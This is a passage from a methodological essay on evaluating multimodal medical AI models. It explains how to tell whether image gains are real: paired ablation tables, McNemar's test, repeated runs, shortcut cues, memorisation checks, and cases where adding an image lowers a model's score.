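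A model can also default to one answer when it has the images. On the yes-or-no question of whether a scan was abnormal, GPT-5 scored 27.5% with the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.8%, while always answering No would have scored 28.1%. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes these models reluctant to report an abnormality. A model could have an image gain of −44 points without reading any scans if it answered No to all these questions with the images and Yes to all of them without.

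MedGemma-4B may show a milder form of this switch. With the images, its accuracy on the disease questions fell from 60.9% to 50.2% when Butsanets and colleagues offered "no pathology seen" as an option every time instead of never. They infer that the medical models tend to answer as though disease is present. If so, MedGemma-4B favours disease answers when it has a scan and normal answers when it has none, and part of its gain from the images comes from that change in default answer.

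Evaluators can guard against all this with almost no extra work. For each condition, they should publish how often the model gave each answer, its accuracy broken down by correct answer, and the score of the best constant answer. On yes-or-no questions, balanced accuracy provides much of this protection, but only if some correct answers are Yes and others are No. If every correct answer is Yes, a model that always answers Yes scores 100%.

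### Why image questions and other questions are not a pair

The accuracies with and without images must come from the same questions. Some studies instead compare questions that have an image with questions that never had one, and the difference in accuracy can be mistaken for a gain from seeing the images.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models were tested in 12 configurations, which differed in prompt and, for GPT-5.2, in reasoning effort. The researchers supplied the images by hand for the medical examination, but an automated pipeline sent only the text for nursing and pharmacy. The psychology examination had no image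 questions.

| Examination | Images | Accuracy on image questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Nursing and pharmacy | Withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% |

The image questions trail the others by 6.7 points in the medical group, where the models had the images, and by 23.9 points in the nursing group, where they did not. The difference of about 17 points may not measure what the images contribute, because the models never answered the same question both with and without its image. The two groups, with 24 image questions each, may also differ in how much their text reveals. If the nursing questions depend heavily on photographs, that could produce the whole difference even if the medical images were useless.

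García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that these contrasts do not isolate visual competence. They measured full-input accuracy on one set of questions and text-only accuracy on another. Asking the medical questions again without their images, and the other questions with theirs, would turn the study into an ablation and would take a few hundred more answers.

*Enhancing medical education with AI* (2026) reports an even larger gap in radiology, where seven models averaged 95% on text questions and 65% on image questions. This gap is useful to know about because a high overall score could hide it, but it doesn't show how much the models relied on the images. They might have scored either 30% or 65% on the same image questions with the images withheld.

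### The paired table

When a model has answered every question with and without the images, the evaluator can sort the questions into the same four groups that JMed48k uses. The table shows these groups for two invented models on the same 1,000 questions.

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 600 | 400 |
| Right only with the image (helped) | 50 | 250 |
| Right only without the image (harmed) | 0 | 200 |
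| Wrong both ways | 350 | 150 |
| Full-input accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Text-only accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Both models have an image gain of 5 points and a mirage score of 92%. But the image changed the result on 50 questions for Model X, always for the better, and on 450 for Model Y, nearly half of them for the worse. A hospital choosing between the models would want to know about this difference.

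The image gain is the number of answers helped minus the number harmed, divided by the number of questions. If a paper publishes only the two accuracies, a reader can still work out limits on the number harmed, which cannot exceed the number right without the image or the number wrong with it. If accuracy on 1,000 questions is 65% with the images and 60% without them, the images may have harmed from 0 to 350 answers. Gemini-3-Pro had 758 right answers on MedXpertQA-MM without the images and about 444 wrong answers with them, so the images may have harmed from 0 to about 444 of its answers.

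### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether a difference between two paired accuracies is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the questions that the model got right both with and without the image, or wrong both times, because they don't contribute to the difference. If the image made no net difference, the model would be equally likely to get each remaining question right only with the image or only without it. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

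For *b* questions helped and *c* harmed, the usual approximation is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. When fewer than about 25 questions changed, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Model X's split of 50 to 0 is like tossing 50 heads in a row, and χ² is 50. For Model Y, χ² is 2,500 ÷ 450, or about 5.6, and the p-value is about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the image gain runs from 3.6 to 6.4 points for Model X and from 0.9 to 9.1 for Model Y, so the same 5 points are much less certain when many answers change in both directions.

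*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (2025) applied the exact version to eight models on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination. The images significantly improved the accuracy of two models. They may also have helped some of the other six, because the test can miss a gain of 5 points, or about 12 questions. The p-value for that gain would be about 0.02 if the images corrected 18 answers and made 6 wrong, but about 0.08 if they corrected 26 and made 14 wrong. A later study of the same examination, *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026), used 327 questions and newer models. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 74.3% without images to 85.3% with them (p < 0.001), while GPT-5.1 did not improve.

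The limits on the paired table allow a check of some results published without one. On the 1,000 chest X-ray cases of Restrepo and colleagues, MedGemma scored 76% with the image and 81% without it. At most, the image could have helped in 190 cases and harmed in 240. Even then the p-value is about 0.02, so random variation between cases is an unlikely explanation. For PathoJev's gain of three answers out of 90, even the table with the fewest changes, three questions harmed and none helped, has a p-value of 0.25, so no possible table would make that gain significant.

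McNemar's test only compares the number of questions the images helped with the number they harmed, so it can miss harm that is offset by help. If the images helped on 200 questions and harmed on 200 others, the p-value would be 1.

### Why a single run cannot establish harm

Some of the 200 questions in Model Y's "harmed" row may be there by chance rather than because the image did damage. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Asadi and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, which leaves this randomness in, because OpenAI's interface did not accept 0 for its reasoning models.

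Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of answering a question correctly with or without the image. In one run with the image and one without, the chance that it is right only with the image is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that it is right only without it is the same. If *p* is 0.6 on 833 questions, we would expect about 200 questions in the "helped" row and 200 in the "harmed" row by chance. Model Y could therefore be a less consistent version of Model X, with 50 answers that the image really improved and none that it made worse.

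Running each condition twice, with and without the image, gives a first indication of how often results change by chance. If two runs of the same condition differ by about 200 questions in each direction, Model Y's 200 harmed questions are probably noise, but if they differ by only about 20, most of the harm is real.

Identifying which questions the model answers worse with the image takes more runs. If it gets a question right in nine of ten runs without the image but only two of ten with it, that question is a good candidate. Among a thousand questions, chance can still occasionally produce such a gap, so the evaluator should confirm the candidates with fresh runs. This is essential when the candidates come from a single run per condition, because the model will get many of them right with the image the next time.

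Ten runs on 60 questions are still a test of 60 questions, and entering them into McNemar's test as 600 would make the result look far more certain than it is. A better method is to calculate, for each question, the share of runs that were right with the image minus the share right without it. The average of these differences is the image gain, and their variation across questions gives its confidence interval. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they warn that their intervals leave out the variation between runs. The 2026 study of the Japanese examination included a check with five runs on the exam's 2025 questions.

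Some evaluations have no randomness to measure. Ma and colleagues always took the most probable letter, so a second run would give the same results. The answers could still depend on trivial features of the prompt, so repeat runs should vary the order of the options and the wording of the question. For scans that did not show the disease in question, Butsanets and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered No 73.7% of the time if the question began "Are there signs of", and 8.4% of the time if it began "Is there evidence of". The two wordings were used with different scans, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 65 points.

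## Testing whether the text gives the answer away

Repeated runs can show that a model reliably answers a question without its image, but not how. The model may have used a cue in the wording, remembered the question from its training data, or worked out the answer from the patient's history as a doctor would. Evaluators can distinguish these possibilities by changing something other than the image, such as the answer options, the wording, the age of the questions or who answers them.

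### Four stress tests

A series of stress tests published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 began by removing the images from diagnostic quizzes in NEJM and JAMA. The table shows GPT-5's results. Random guessing would score 20% on NEJM's five-option questions and about 25% on JAMA's.

| Quiz | Full-input accuracy | Text-only accuracy | Image gain (points) | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
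| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 13.3 | 78% |
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 3.7 | 94% |

A high score on either quiz therefore doesn't prove that a model can read the pictures, but the test doesn't rule out any of the other explanations for the score. JAMA's cases come with a fairly long patient history, so GPT-5 could have reached 82.9% by good clinical reasoning, by exploiting the answer options, or by remembering cases that the journal had published with their answers.

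The second test used 175 questions that clinicians had judged to need the image. GPT-5 answered 66 of them (37.7%) correctly without the image. Guessing among five options would yield about 35 correct answers, and luck would almost never produce a gap that large. GPT-4o got six right (3.4%), because refusals counted as errors.

If the clinicians were right, sound inference from the history cannot explain GPT-5's 31 extra correct answers. But such judgements can be wrong. The Italian exam questions had all passed a similar check, yet GPT-4o identified a harmless skin growth from its written description.

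The third test changed the order of the options. A model that favours one letter, or remembers that the answer was B, should lose accuracy when the answer moves, while a model that reasons from the content should not. The researchers report that even slight changes to a prompt could confuse leading models, which suggests that their answers don't depend only on medical content. Reordering can't reveal every shortcut, because an unusually long option still stands out in a new position, and a model that remembers the wording of the answer will find it anywhere in the list. Some answers also change between identical runs, so the effect of reordering should be judged against a second run in the original order.

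The fourth test replaced the wrong options, known as distractors. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell to 20%, the chance level, and its full-input accuracy rose to 90.9%.

The fall is the most informative result of the four. If the question text had pointed to the right diagnosis, it should still have done so with different distractors. For example, a tall young smoker with sudden chest pain and quiet breath sounds probably has a pneumothorax whatever the other options are, and changing them to gout, cataract and ringworm only makes the question easier. GPT-5's advantage over chance therefore probably depended on the original options. The right answer may have stood out among them, or GPT-5 may have recognised the whole set from a published quiz, and replacing the distractors would disrupt either effect.

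The rise to 90.9% is a reason to interpret large image gains cautiously. On the altered questions, GPT-5's gain is about 71 points, although the model and the images are the same. The new distractors were presumably easier to rule out by looking at the image. A benchmark with weak distractors can therefore produce a large image gain while requiring little more than coarse visual distinctions, such as telling a rash from a fracture.

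### What the options reveal on their own

An options-only test withholds the question as well as the image. If a model still chose the right answer to the invented pneumothorax question, the likely reason would be the extra detail in that answer.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on their 13 open-model configurations, along with a less common one that supplies the image and the options but no question text. These are the averages over six datasets:

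| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Question text and options | 54.0% |
| Everything | 62.6% |

Chance is about 20% on most of these datasets, so the options alone raise the score by roughly 10 points. Adding the question text raises it by another 24 points, and then adding the image raises it by 9. Most of the models' above-chance score without images therefore comes from the question text rather than the form of the options.

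The image adds 14 points when the question text is missing but only 9 when it is present, so some of the information in the images is evidently also in the text. One would expect that overlap in ordinary medicine, where a patient's history and images are evidence of the same disease.

An options-only score above chance can reflect knowledge of how common diseases are, as well as clues the question writer left, such as an option's length or grammar. If four of the options are diseases that most doctors never see and the fifth is common, choosing the common one is a reasonable guess that requires medical knowledge. A rule that uses no medical knowledge, such as always choosing the longest option, measures the effect of the writer's clues more cleanly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that this rule would have scored 34.6% on the 839 Spanish examination questions, where chance is 25%.

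Yes-or-no questions need a different version of the test, because their options never vary. The closest equivalent is to give the model only the name of the finding and check whether its answers depend on how common that finding is. If a benchmark asks about pneumonia mostly in patients who have it and about rib fractures mostly in patients who don't, a model can do well by always answering yes for pneumonia and no for rib fractures. Balanced accuracy over the whole benchmark would not reveal this, so the evaluator has to calculate it separately for each finding.

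### Training a model to guess

A general-purpose model will miss some patterns in the text because it was never trained on them. To find out how much a benchmark's text could reveal about the answers, an evaluator can train a model on the text of similar questions and then test it on the text of new ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a guesser of this kind on answer options, without any information about the patients. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, one of their six datasets, where chance is 20%, and 51.7% on the JAMA quiz. On AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students and doctors, it scored 33.0%, where chance is 17.2%. Its advantage over chance was smaller on the other three datasets. The guesser also received the name of each question's source and some features computed from the options, so its MedThinkVQA and JAMA scores may be a little higher than the options alone would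 give. A second guesser that also received the question text scored 53.8% over the six datasets, almost the same as the 54.0% that the 13 configurations averaged without images.

Asadi and colleagues extended the idea with what they call a super-guesser. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions cover whether a finding is present, where it is, and what might have caused it. Most of them are public, but there is also a private test set.

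The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They removed the images from 100,000 of the public training questions and trained the model to answer them, going through the data three times. One small computer with a single AI chip was enough for the work. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

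On the private test set, the super-guesser outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the missing X-rays. Asadi and colleagues judged some of these indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

This proves that ReXVQA contains patterns linking the text of a question to its answer, and that the training and test questions share these patterns. A model without image input could not otherwise beat the radiologists on questions it has never seen. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model can read X-rays.

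The super-guesser's score doesn't prove that the frontier models used those patterns. The super-guesser learned ReXVQA's patterns from 100,000 worked examples, and the researchers gave the other models no such training. Someone who has studied thousands of past exam papers may know that "severe" is rarely the right answer, but a newcomer with the same mark could have got it by knowing the subject. The frontier models may have seen some of the public ReXVQA questions on the web, but the super-guesser's score isn't evidence either way. The radiologists were also new to the benchmark, which is one reason to doubt that beating them means much.

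Some of these patterns may not be faults. Suppose a question asks where the pacemaker is, and the answer in the training data is usually the left side of the chest. A model that learns this has learned something true, since surgeons usually implant pacemakers on the left, but the question is still a poor test of image reading. Other patterns could be accidents of how the benchmark's developers, or the software they used, wrote the distractors. The super-guesser's overall score combines both kinds of pattern.

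A further comparison could show whether the frontier models use the same patterns as the super-guesser. The evaluator would run a frontier model on the test set without images and split the questions by whether the super-guesser got them right. If the frontier model scored at chance in both groups, the patterns would be irrelevant to its full-input score. If it did much better on the questions the super-guesser got right, it might be using the same cues, although both models might instead be drawing on the fact that pacemakers are usually on the left. The evaluator would have to change the cue to tell these explanations apart.

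### Repairing a cue to see whether models use it

Wang and colleagues edited questions to remove suspected cues and tested models on both versions. GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, which had to leave the correct answer and its medical meaning intact. The researchers worked on three kinds of cue:

| Suspected cue | Question pairs | Change in accuracy after repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is clearly the longest or most specific | 306 | −6.6 |
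| Only the correct option names a location, direction, route or threshold | 101 | −4.8 |
| Words such as "always", "never" or "only" make the distractors implausible | 101 | −3.5 |

Each of 17 model configurations answered every version 20 times, so chance variation between runs should largely average out. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

An edit can lower a model's score even if the model hadn't relied on the cue, for instance if clumsy wording makes the question harder. Wang and colleagues therefore checked which wrong options the models chose. In the length repairs, the models chose the edited distractor 9.5 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder in general, errors would have risen for all the distractors. The models seem to have chosen the edited distractor more often because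 it had become longer and more specific.

Adding detail to a distractor can also make it more medically plausible. "Pneumonia" is a weak answer for the young man with chest pain, but "early right-sided pneumonia without fever or cough" accounts for the missing symptoms. A model that chose it might be responding to the medical content rather than the number of words. The researchers acknowledge that changes in plausibility may contribute. A good additional control is to add the same number of words to every option, including the correct one.

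The effect on the published scores may be small. The three sets contain 508 question pairs, and the full collection has 7,706 questions. Even if the sets don't overlap, repairing those questions would lower the collection's average score by about 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues could repair only questions that allowed a safe edit, so the true effect of such cues is probably larger, but the repairs explain only a small part of the 54% text-only accuracy.

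The Spanish examinations also show that cues can be present without making much difference to a model's accuracy. A classifier that García-Hidalgo and colleagues built on surface features scored 34.4%, about as well as the longest-option rule. But those features had no clear association with whether the language models answered correctly (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04). The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, which left little room for cues to help. Cues probably matter more on harder questions, or when the model has less information because the image is missing.

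Ablation also does not detect answers given away by words or arrows inside the image. These disappear with the image, so any answers they reveal count towards the image gain. Wang and colleagues found 65 cases in which text printed in the image could reveal the answer or narrow it down sharply, and they could directly repair only 15. They also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.6 points and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.8, while some other models' outputs often mentioned the marks but their accuracy fell little without them. Whether such a mark is a shortcut depends on what the question tests, as with the chest tube in the first section.

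### A subset with fewer cues

Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions, which they call MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates. They repaired or removed suspected shortcuts and chose questions that were difficult and depended on the image. Accuracy on the subset was 12.3% with only the options, 5.2% with the question text and options, 28.5% with the image and options, and 26.6% with all three.

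A model with no useful cues should still score about 20% by guessing, so rewording the questions to remove cues cannot by itself explain a text-only score of 5.2%. The way the questions were selected can explain it. If the researchers kept mainly questions that models had failed without the image, they would have kept many whose text points towards a wrong option. Any refusals would lower the score further.

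The image gain on this subset is 21 points, more than twice the gain on the full collection. But accuracy with the full input is only a few points above chance, so the gain comes mainly from how badly the models do without the images. It doesn't show that they read these images especially well.

Selecting difficult questions can also raise the share of faulty ones. When Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors on the subset, they attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other cause. They say only that the subset has fewer shortcuts, and that clinicians still need to validate it.

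### When the history is enough

Removing a suspected cue from a medical question makes sense only if it really is a cue, because much of the text is legitimate evidence that a model should use.

Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, examined how model accuracy changes with the amount of text. Their main test used 945 NEJM Image Challenge cases, which vary widely in how much patient history they include. An expanded version, with 1,090 cases in all, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, and model accuracy again rose with informative text.

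GPT-4V Turbo, now an old model, scored highest in the earlier version, with 63% on text and image, 48% on text alone and 37% on the image alone. People who took the same quiz scored 49% with both text and image. The researchers counted refusals as errors, and GPT-4V Turbo often refused when it had neither an image nor a useful question, so 48% probably understates how well it could answer from text alone.

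They then sorted the cases into ten groups by question length in words. In the group with the shortest questions, the model did no better with the question and image than with the image alone, and worse than the human respondents. In the group with the longest questions, it did equally well with and without the image, and much better than the respondents. Its accuracy with both question and image rose by about 10% from each group to the next, relative to the previous group. The other three models showed the same trend. The respondents did no better on long questions than on short ones.

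This pattern is some evidence that the models infer the answer from the history. A cue in the options should help about equally whether the question has five words or a hundred, so it would not explain why accuracy rises with length. Memory of the question might explain the rise, because a long and distinctive question is easier to recognise than "What is the diagnosis?"

The human result is harder to interpret. Buckley and colleagues note that radiologists and pathologists use written information, so it would be odd if people ignored the history, as the result seems to suggest. The journal's editors may give more background when the image is harder, and the help from the text and the difficulty of the image could cancel out for human readers. The respondents were also taking a public quiz and may have read the long histories in a hurry. Most importantly, they always had the image, and nobody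 measured how well they would have done from the text alone. The comparison can therefore show that the models gained more from long questions than the respondents did, but not whether a competent doctor could have reached the same answers without the image.

Individual cases show that inference can be hard to distinguish from a shortcut. One question concerned skin lesions in a recent immigrant from Pakistan. Without the photograph, GPT-4V inferred leprosy from how common the disease is there, and it correctly noted that loss of sensation, which this patient did not have, is common in leprosy but not universal. With the photograph alone, it chose a different disease. Most human respondents got this question wrong.

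Another question showed a rash under ultraviolet light and mentioned the light in its text. Without the picture, GPT-4V answered erythrasma, explaining that ultraviolet light can specifically identify that condition. This is medically correct, and a dermatologist might think the same. But if the question is meant to test whether someone can recognise the coral-red glow of erythrasma, mentioning the light gives the answer away.

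Wang and colleagues tested details like the immigrant's origin more systematically. In 302 questions, they deleted or neutralised background such as travel, occupation, housing or substance use, keeping the core medical content. They then counted how often a model that had cited such a detail went from a right answer to a wrong one without it. MedGemma-27B often cited the details but seldom depended on them to answer correctly. GPT-5.4 and the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B depended on them more. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since a travel history can be the best evidence available. They treat the result as information about the benchmark, not as a general measure of bias in the models.

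Buckley and colleagues also added false text to 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. Accuracy fell to 27% when a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, and to 6.8% when an invented patient history pointed to one. Some fall was inevitable because the researchers had selected questions the model got right, but these drops are far too large for that to be the main reason.

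The researchers describe this as anchoring on misleading text. That seems fair for the colleague's suggestion, which the model accepted in 68% of cases, sometimes despite an obvious finding in the picture. The description fits the invented histories less clearly, because in ordinary practice a patient's history is true, and a doctor who sees an ambiguous rash should let the history change the diagnosis. The experiment does show that text can override an image the model would have read correctly without it. A model that relies on text in this way will have a small image gain whenever the history is informative, even if it can read the images.

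A smaller part of the study used 69 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a physician graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses. Adding the images had no effect or made the lists worse. These records describe the patient at length, so they are close to the extreme case in which the history alone is enough to make the diagnosis.

### Memorised questions

A model may also answer correctly without the image because its training data included the question and its answer. Journals and question banks publish their cases with explanations, and models train on huge amounts of text from the web. The model need not have memorized the question word for word, since a vague association between a phrase in the question and one of the options is enough to raise the score.

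Buckley and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing cases by publication date. GPT-4V Turbo's training data ended in April 2023. GPT-4V's accuracy was 89% on 35 cases published after that month and 79% on 273 cases published from 2018 through April 2023. If memorization had raised the scores on older cases, accuracy on the newer ones should have been lower. They also searched the web for the newer cases' images and text, and found no sign that they had appeared before the journal published them.

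The human respondents serve as a control. They scored 49% on the newer cases and 51% on the older ones, so the newer ones were probably not much easier to read. Without such a control, a model's lower score on new questions might just mean that the questions were harder.

Still, there are only 35 newer cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the score on them is wide, from 73% to 97%. Taken at face value, the two results suggest a memory advantage of only about two points. But newer cases in this quiz also tend to have longer questions, which help the model even if they don't help people, and this could hide a larger advantage for the older cases. A better comparison would match old and new cases by question length.

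New questions avoid most of these problems. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested models released before the Spanish examinations took place, so the models could not have been trained on those exams. Unless the examiners reused old questions, the high scores must come from something other than memorization.

One of those scores is the 71.2% on the nursing and pharmacy questions whose images were withheld, so models can evidently do well on new image questions without the images. This doesn't show whether they reasoned from the text or picked up cues, because new questions by experienced examiners can have the same faults as old ones.

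An evaluator who cannot write new questions can reword the old ones. Changing the names, numbers and sentence order while keeping the medical content the same should make a question harder to recognise but no harder to answer. If text-only accuracy falls sharply, a likely reason is that the model had memorised the original questions. A small fall is harder to interpret because rewording alone can change a model's answers. The evaluator should therefore also reword some questions that the model cannot have seen and compare the two falls.

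A model may be unable to report whether it has seen a question, so asking it is not a useful test. A better test is to supply the first half of the question and see whether the model can complete it, down to the original distractors. If it can, that would be strong evidence of memorization. Failure would prove little, because a model can associate a question with its answer without being able to reproduce the question's text.

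### Clinicians answering without the image

None of these tests shows directly that the history is sufficient to answer the questions. To show that, clinicians would have to answer them without the images. In the second stress test, clinicians judged that 175 questions needed an image, but this is a different task and is easier to get wrong.

The next table shows what one would expect if a single explanation accounted for a model's text-only score.

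| Test | Cue in the wording | Memorised question | Sound inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | Above chance if the cue is in the options | Above chance if the model recognises the set | Near chance, apart from how common the diseases are |
| Cue repaired, medicine unchanged | Accuracy falls | Little change unless the edit disguises the question | Little change |
| Fresh questions by the same writers | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
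| Clinicians without the image | Low, unless they spot the cue | Low | High |

No row in the table separates all three explanations. Fresh questions expose memory well but can't distinguish cues from inference. Testing clinicians can show that inference is possible, but not that the model inferred anything. Suppose a model and a group of clinicians both score 65% without images. If they answer largely the same questions correctly, sound inference becomes the simplest explanation. If they answer different ones correctly, the equal scores are a coincidence, and the questions that only the model gets right should be examined more closely.

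A model can also outscore the clinicians without using cues or memorized answers. It may have learned more about rare diseases, or about how common they are in a particular country, as in the leprosy case. Low clinician scores are therefore a reason to suspect cues or memorization, but they do not confirm it. To investigate further, the evaluator can remove the options and ask for a written diagnosis. A model that inferred leprosy from the history can usually still write "leprosy", whereas one that relied on the length of the options cannot. A model may also reproduce a memorized answer without the options, so this test works best on new or reworded questions.

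The clinicians should work in the relevant specialty and answer under conditions as close to the model's as possible, with the same text and options and a required answer even when they would prefer to see the image. No clinician should see a question with its image before answering it without the image. One solution is to divide the clinicians into two groups and show each group the images for a different half of the questions. This also measures the clinicians' image gain, which is a better baseline for the model's gain than zero. If experienced clinicians gain only 5 points from a benchmark's images, a model that gains 4 has not necessarily ignored the images.

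## Testing whether the image itself misleads

Wording cues, memorised questions and informative clinical histories can all make an image unnecessary, but they can't explain why a model scores lower with the image than without it. Several teams have reported this drop. To interpret it, an evaluator has to know what the text contained, where the answer key came from, and how the model answers when it can't read the image.

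### Two studies in which the image lowered the score

In *Why Text Prevails*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eleven systems: four open vision-language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five systems built on GPT-4o. In some of those five, several copies of GPT-4o discuss each case. One task was to classify people in OASIS-3, a brain-scan dataset, as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The other was to list which of 14 conditions were present in cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and their reports. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the systems.

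| System | Alzheimer's: text | Alzheimer's: image | Alzheimer's: both | Chest: text | Chest: image | Chest: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 12.8 | 83.1 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 35.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 79.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 43.5 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 14.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 32.0 | 4.0 | 23.5 |
| Debating (GPT-4o) | 57.1 | 5.3 | 79.7 | 59.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 |
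| MedAgents (GPT-4o) | 84.4 | 19.2 | 84.2 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 24.5 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that systems consistently do better with text alone than with the other inputs. Their chest results mostly support this, since eight of the eleven systems did worse when given the image as well as the text. But on the Alzheimer's task, five of the eleven did better with both, and two of those gained more than 20 points.

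For the Alzheimer's task, the text contained the results of cognitive and psychological tests, which doctors rely on heavily to diagnose dementia. The image was three slices from the middle of a three-dimensional scan, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and even a neuroradiologist might learn little from it.

Some scores are too low to be explained by a failure to interpret the image. Random guessing among three stages would score about 33%, but GPT-4o scored 12.8% from the image alone, and InstructBLIP fell from 79.3% to 8.8% when it received the image with the text. These models may have defaulted to an uncommon stage, or written replies that the scoring did not accept. When Dai and colleagues put three labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's image-only score rose to 57.3%. Three examples are probably too few to teach a model to stage Alzheimer's disease, but they can easily change its default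 answer.

For the chest task, the text was an edited version of the findings in the radiologist's report, and the MIMIC-CXR labels come from software that reads those reports. The text-only systems therefore received nearly the same text that the labels came from. Answers also had to match the full list of conditions, so naming one extra condition made an answer wrong even if that condition was visible on the film. Each test used a random sample of 200 cases. If the text-only and combined samples were different, GPT-4o's fall from 46% to 41% could easily be due to chance, but the debating system's fall from 59% to 16% is too large for that.

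In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured the effect on a much larger scale. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases from MIMIC-CXR, 13 about particular findings and one about whether the film showed anything acute. The model answered with the report, with the image, with both and with neither. These are its balanced accuracies over all 44,786 answers in each condition:

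| | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Without the report | 0.500 | 0.665 |
| With the report | 0.770 | 0.717 |

The image raised balanced accuracy by 0.165 when the model had no report and lowered it by 0.053 when it had one. The difference between those effects is called the interaction:

(0.717 − 0.770) − (0.665 − 0.500) = −0.053 − 0.165 = −0.218

The interaction measures how much the report changes the value of the image. Most of it here is ordinary overlap, because the image and the report describe the same chest. If adding the image to the report had left the score unchanged, the interaction would still have been −0.165. The remaining 0.053 is the drop in score from adding the image to the report.

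The figures also depend on the averaging method. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy for each question separately and then took the mean, the image added only 0.076 when the model did not have the report, and the interaction shrank to −0.128. The pooled figures are larger partly because a model can raise them by answering Yes more often to some questions than to others, which it can do without reading any particular film.

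When the model had the report, adding the image mainly made it more likely to answer Yes. Its sensitivity, the share of present findings to which it answered Yes, rose from 0.767 to 0.834. Its specificity, the share of absent findings to which it answered No, fell from 0.773 to 0.601. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell on all 14 questions. The largest change was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, where specificity fell from 0.594 to 0.077. When the model had only the image, it answered Yes to the support-device question in every case, so its answer cannot have depended on what the image showed.

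In a second version of the experiment, with one question per case, adding the image to the report raised plain accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1% but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.927 to 0.908. The two scores moved in opposite directions because the image led to more Yes answers, and Yes was the right answer to 2,707 of the 3,199 questions.

The answer key complicates this because software derived it from the radiologist's report. Someone who knew the report and the software's rules would therefore have no uncertainty about the key. In the notation of the first section, with R for the report, H(A | Q, R) = 0. The image then adds no information about the key, so I(A; V | Q, R) = 0, and an ideal reader of this benchmark would ignore the image whenever the report was available. A real model can still gain from the image if it has misread the report, but it loses a point whenever it correctly identifies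 something the radiologist did not write down.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues accordingly warn that neither version of the experiment shows that the image misleads.

### Four causes and the tests for them

An image can lower a score in at least four ways, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Deciding test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The image is atypical and fools experts too | Experts answer with and without the image | The experts also do worse with it |
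| The image is sound but the model misreads it | The image without the history, then a radiologist's written findings in place of the image | The model is wrong from the image and right from the written findings |
| Any image disturbs the model | The same text with an unrelated image | The score falls about as far as it does with the real image |
| The answer key comes from text | A fresh expert reading of the image as the key | The fall shrinks or disappears |

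### Images that fool experts

In the invented example of the man with a pulmonary embolism, a fold of skin on the film looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the film misleads, doctors who see it should choose the right answer less often than equally qualified doctors who read only the history.

Researchers have to compare accuracy with and without the image on each question, because a set of images that helps on average can still include a few that mislead. This requires many doctors per question. If eight of ten doctors answer a question correctly without the image and three of another ten do so with it, the p-value is about 0.07, and many gaps of that size would arise by chance in a benchmark of a thousand questions.

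An evaluator can reduce the work by using models' results to choose which questions to show doctors. A question is worth showing if, over repeated runs, several models reliably answer it correctly without the image and incorrectly with it. The doctors' answers would reveal whether the models share a weakness that doctors don't have.

The correct answer must also come from something other than the image, such as a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness. If a panel of radiologists sets the answer key from the same image and the image misleads them, the key will be wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

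### Sound images that the model misreads

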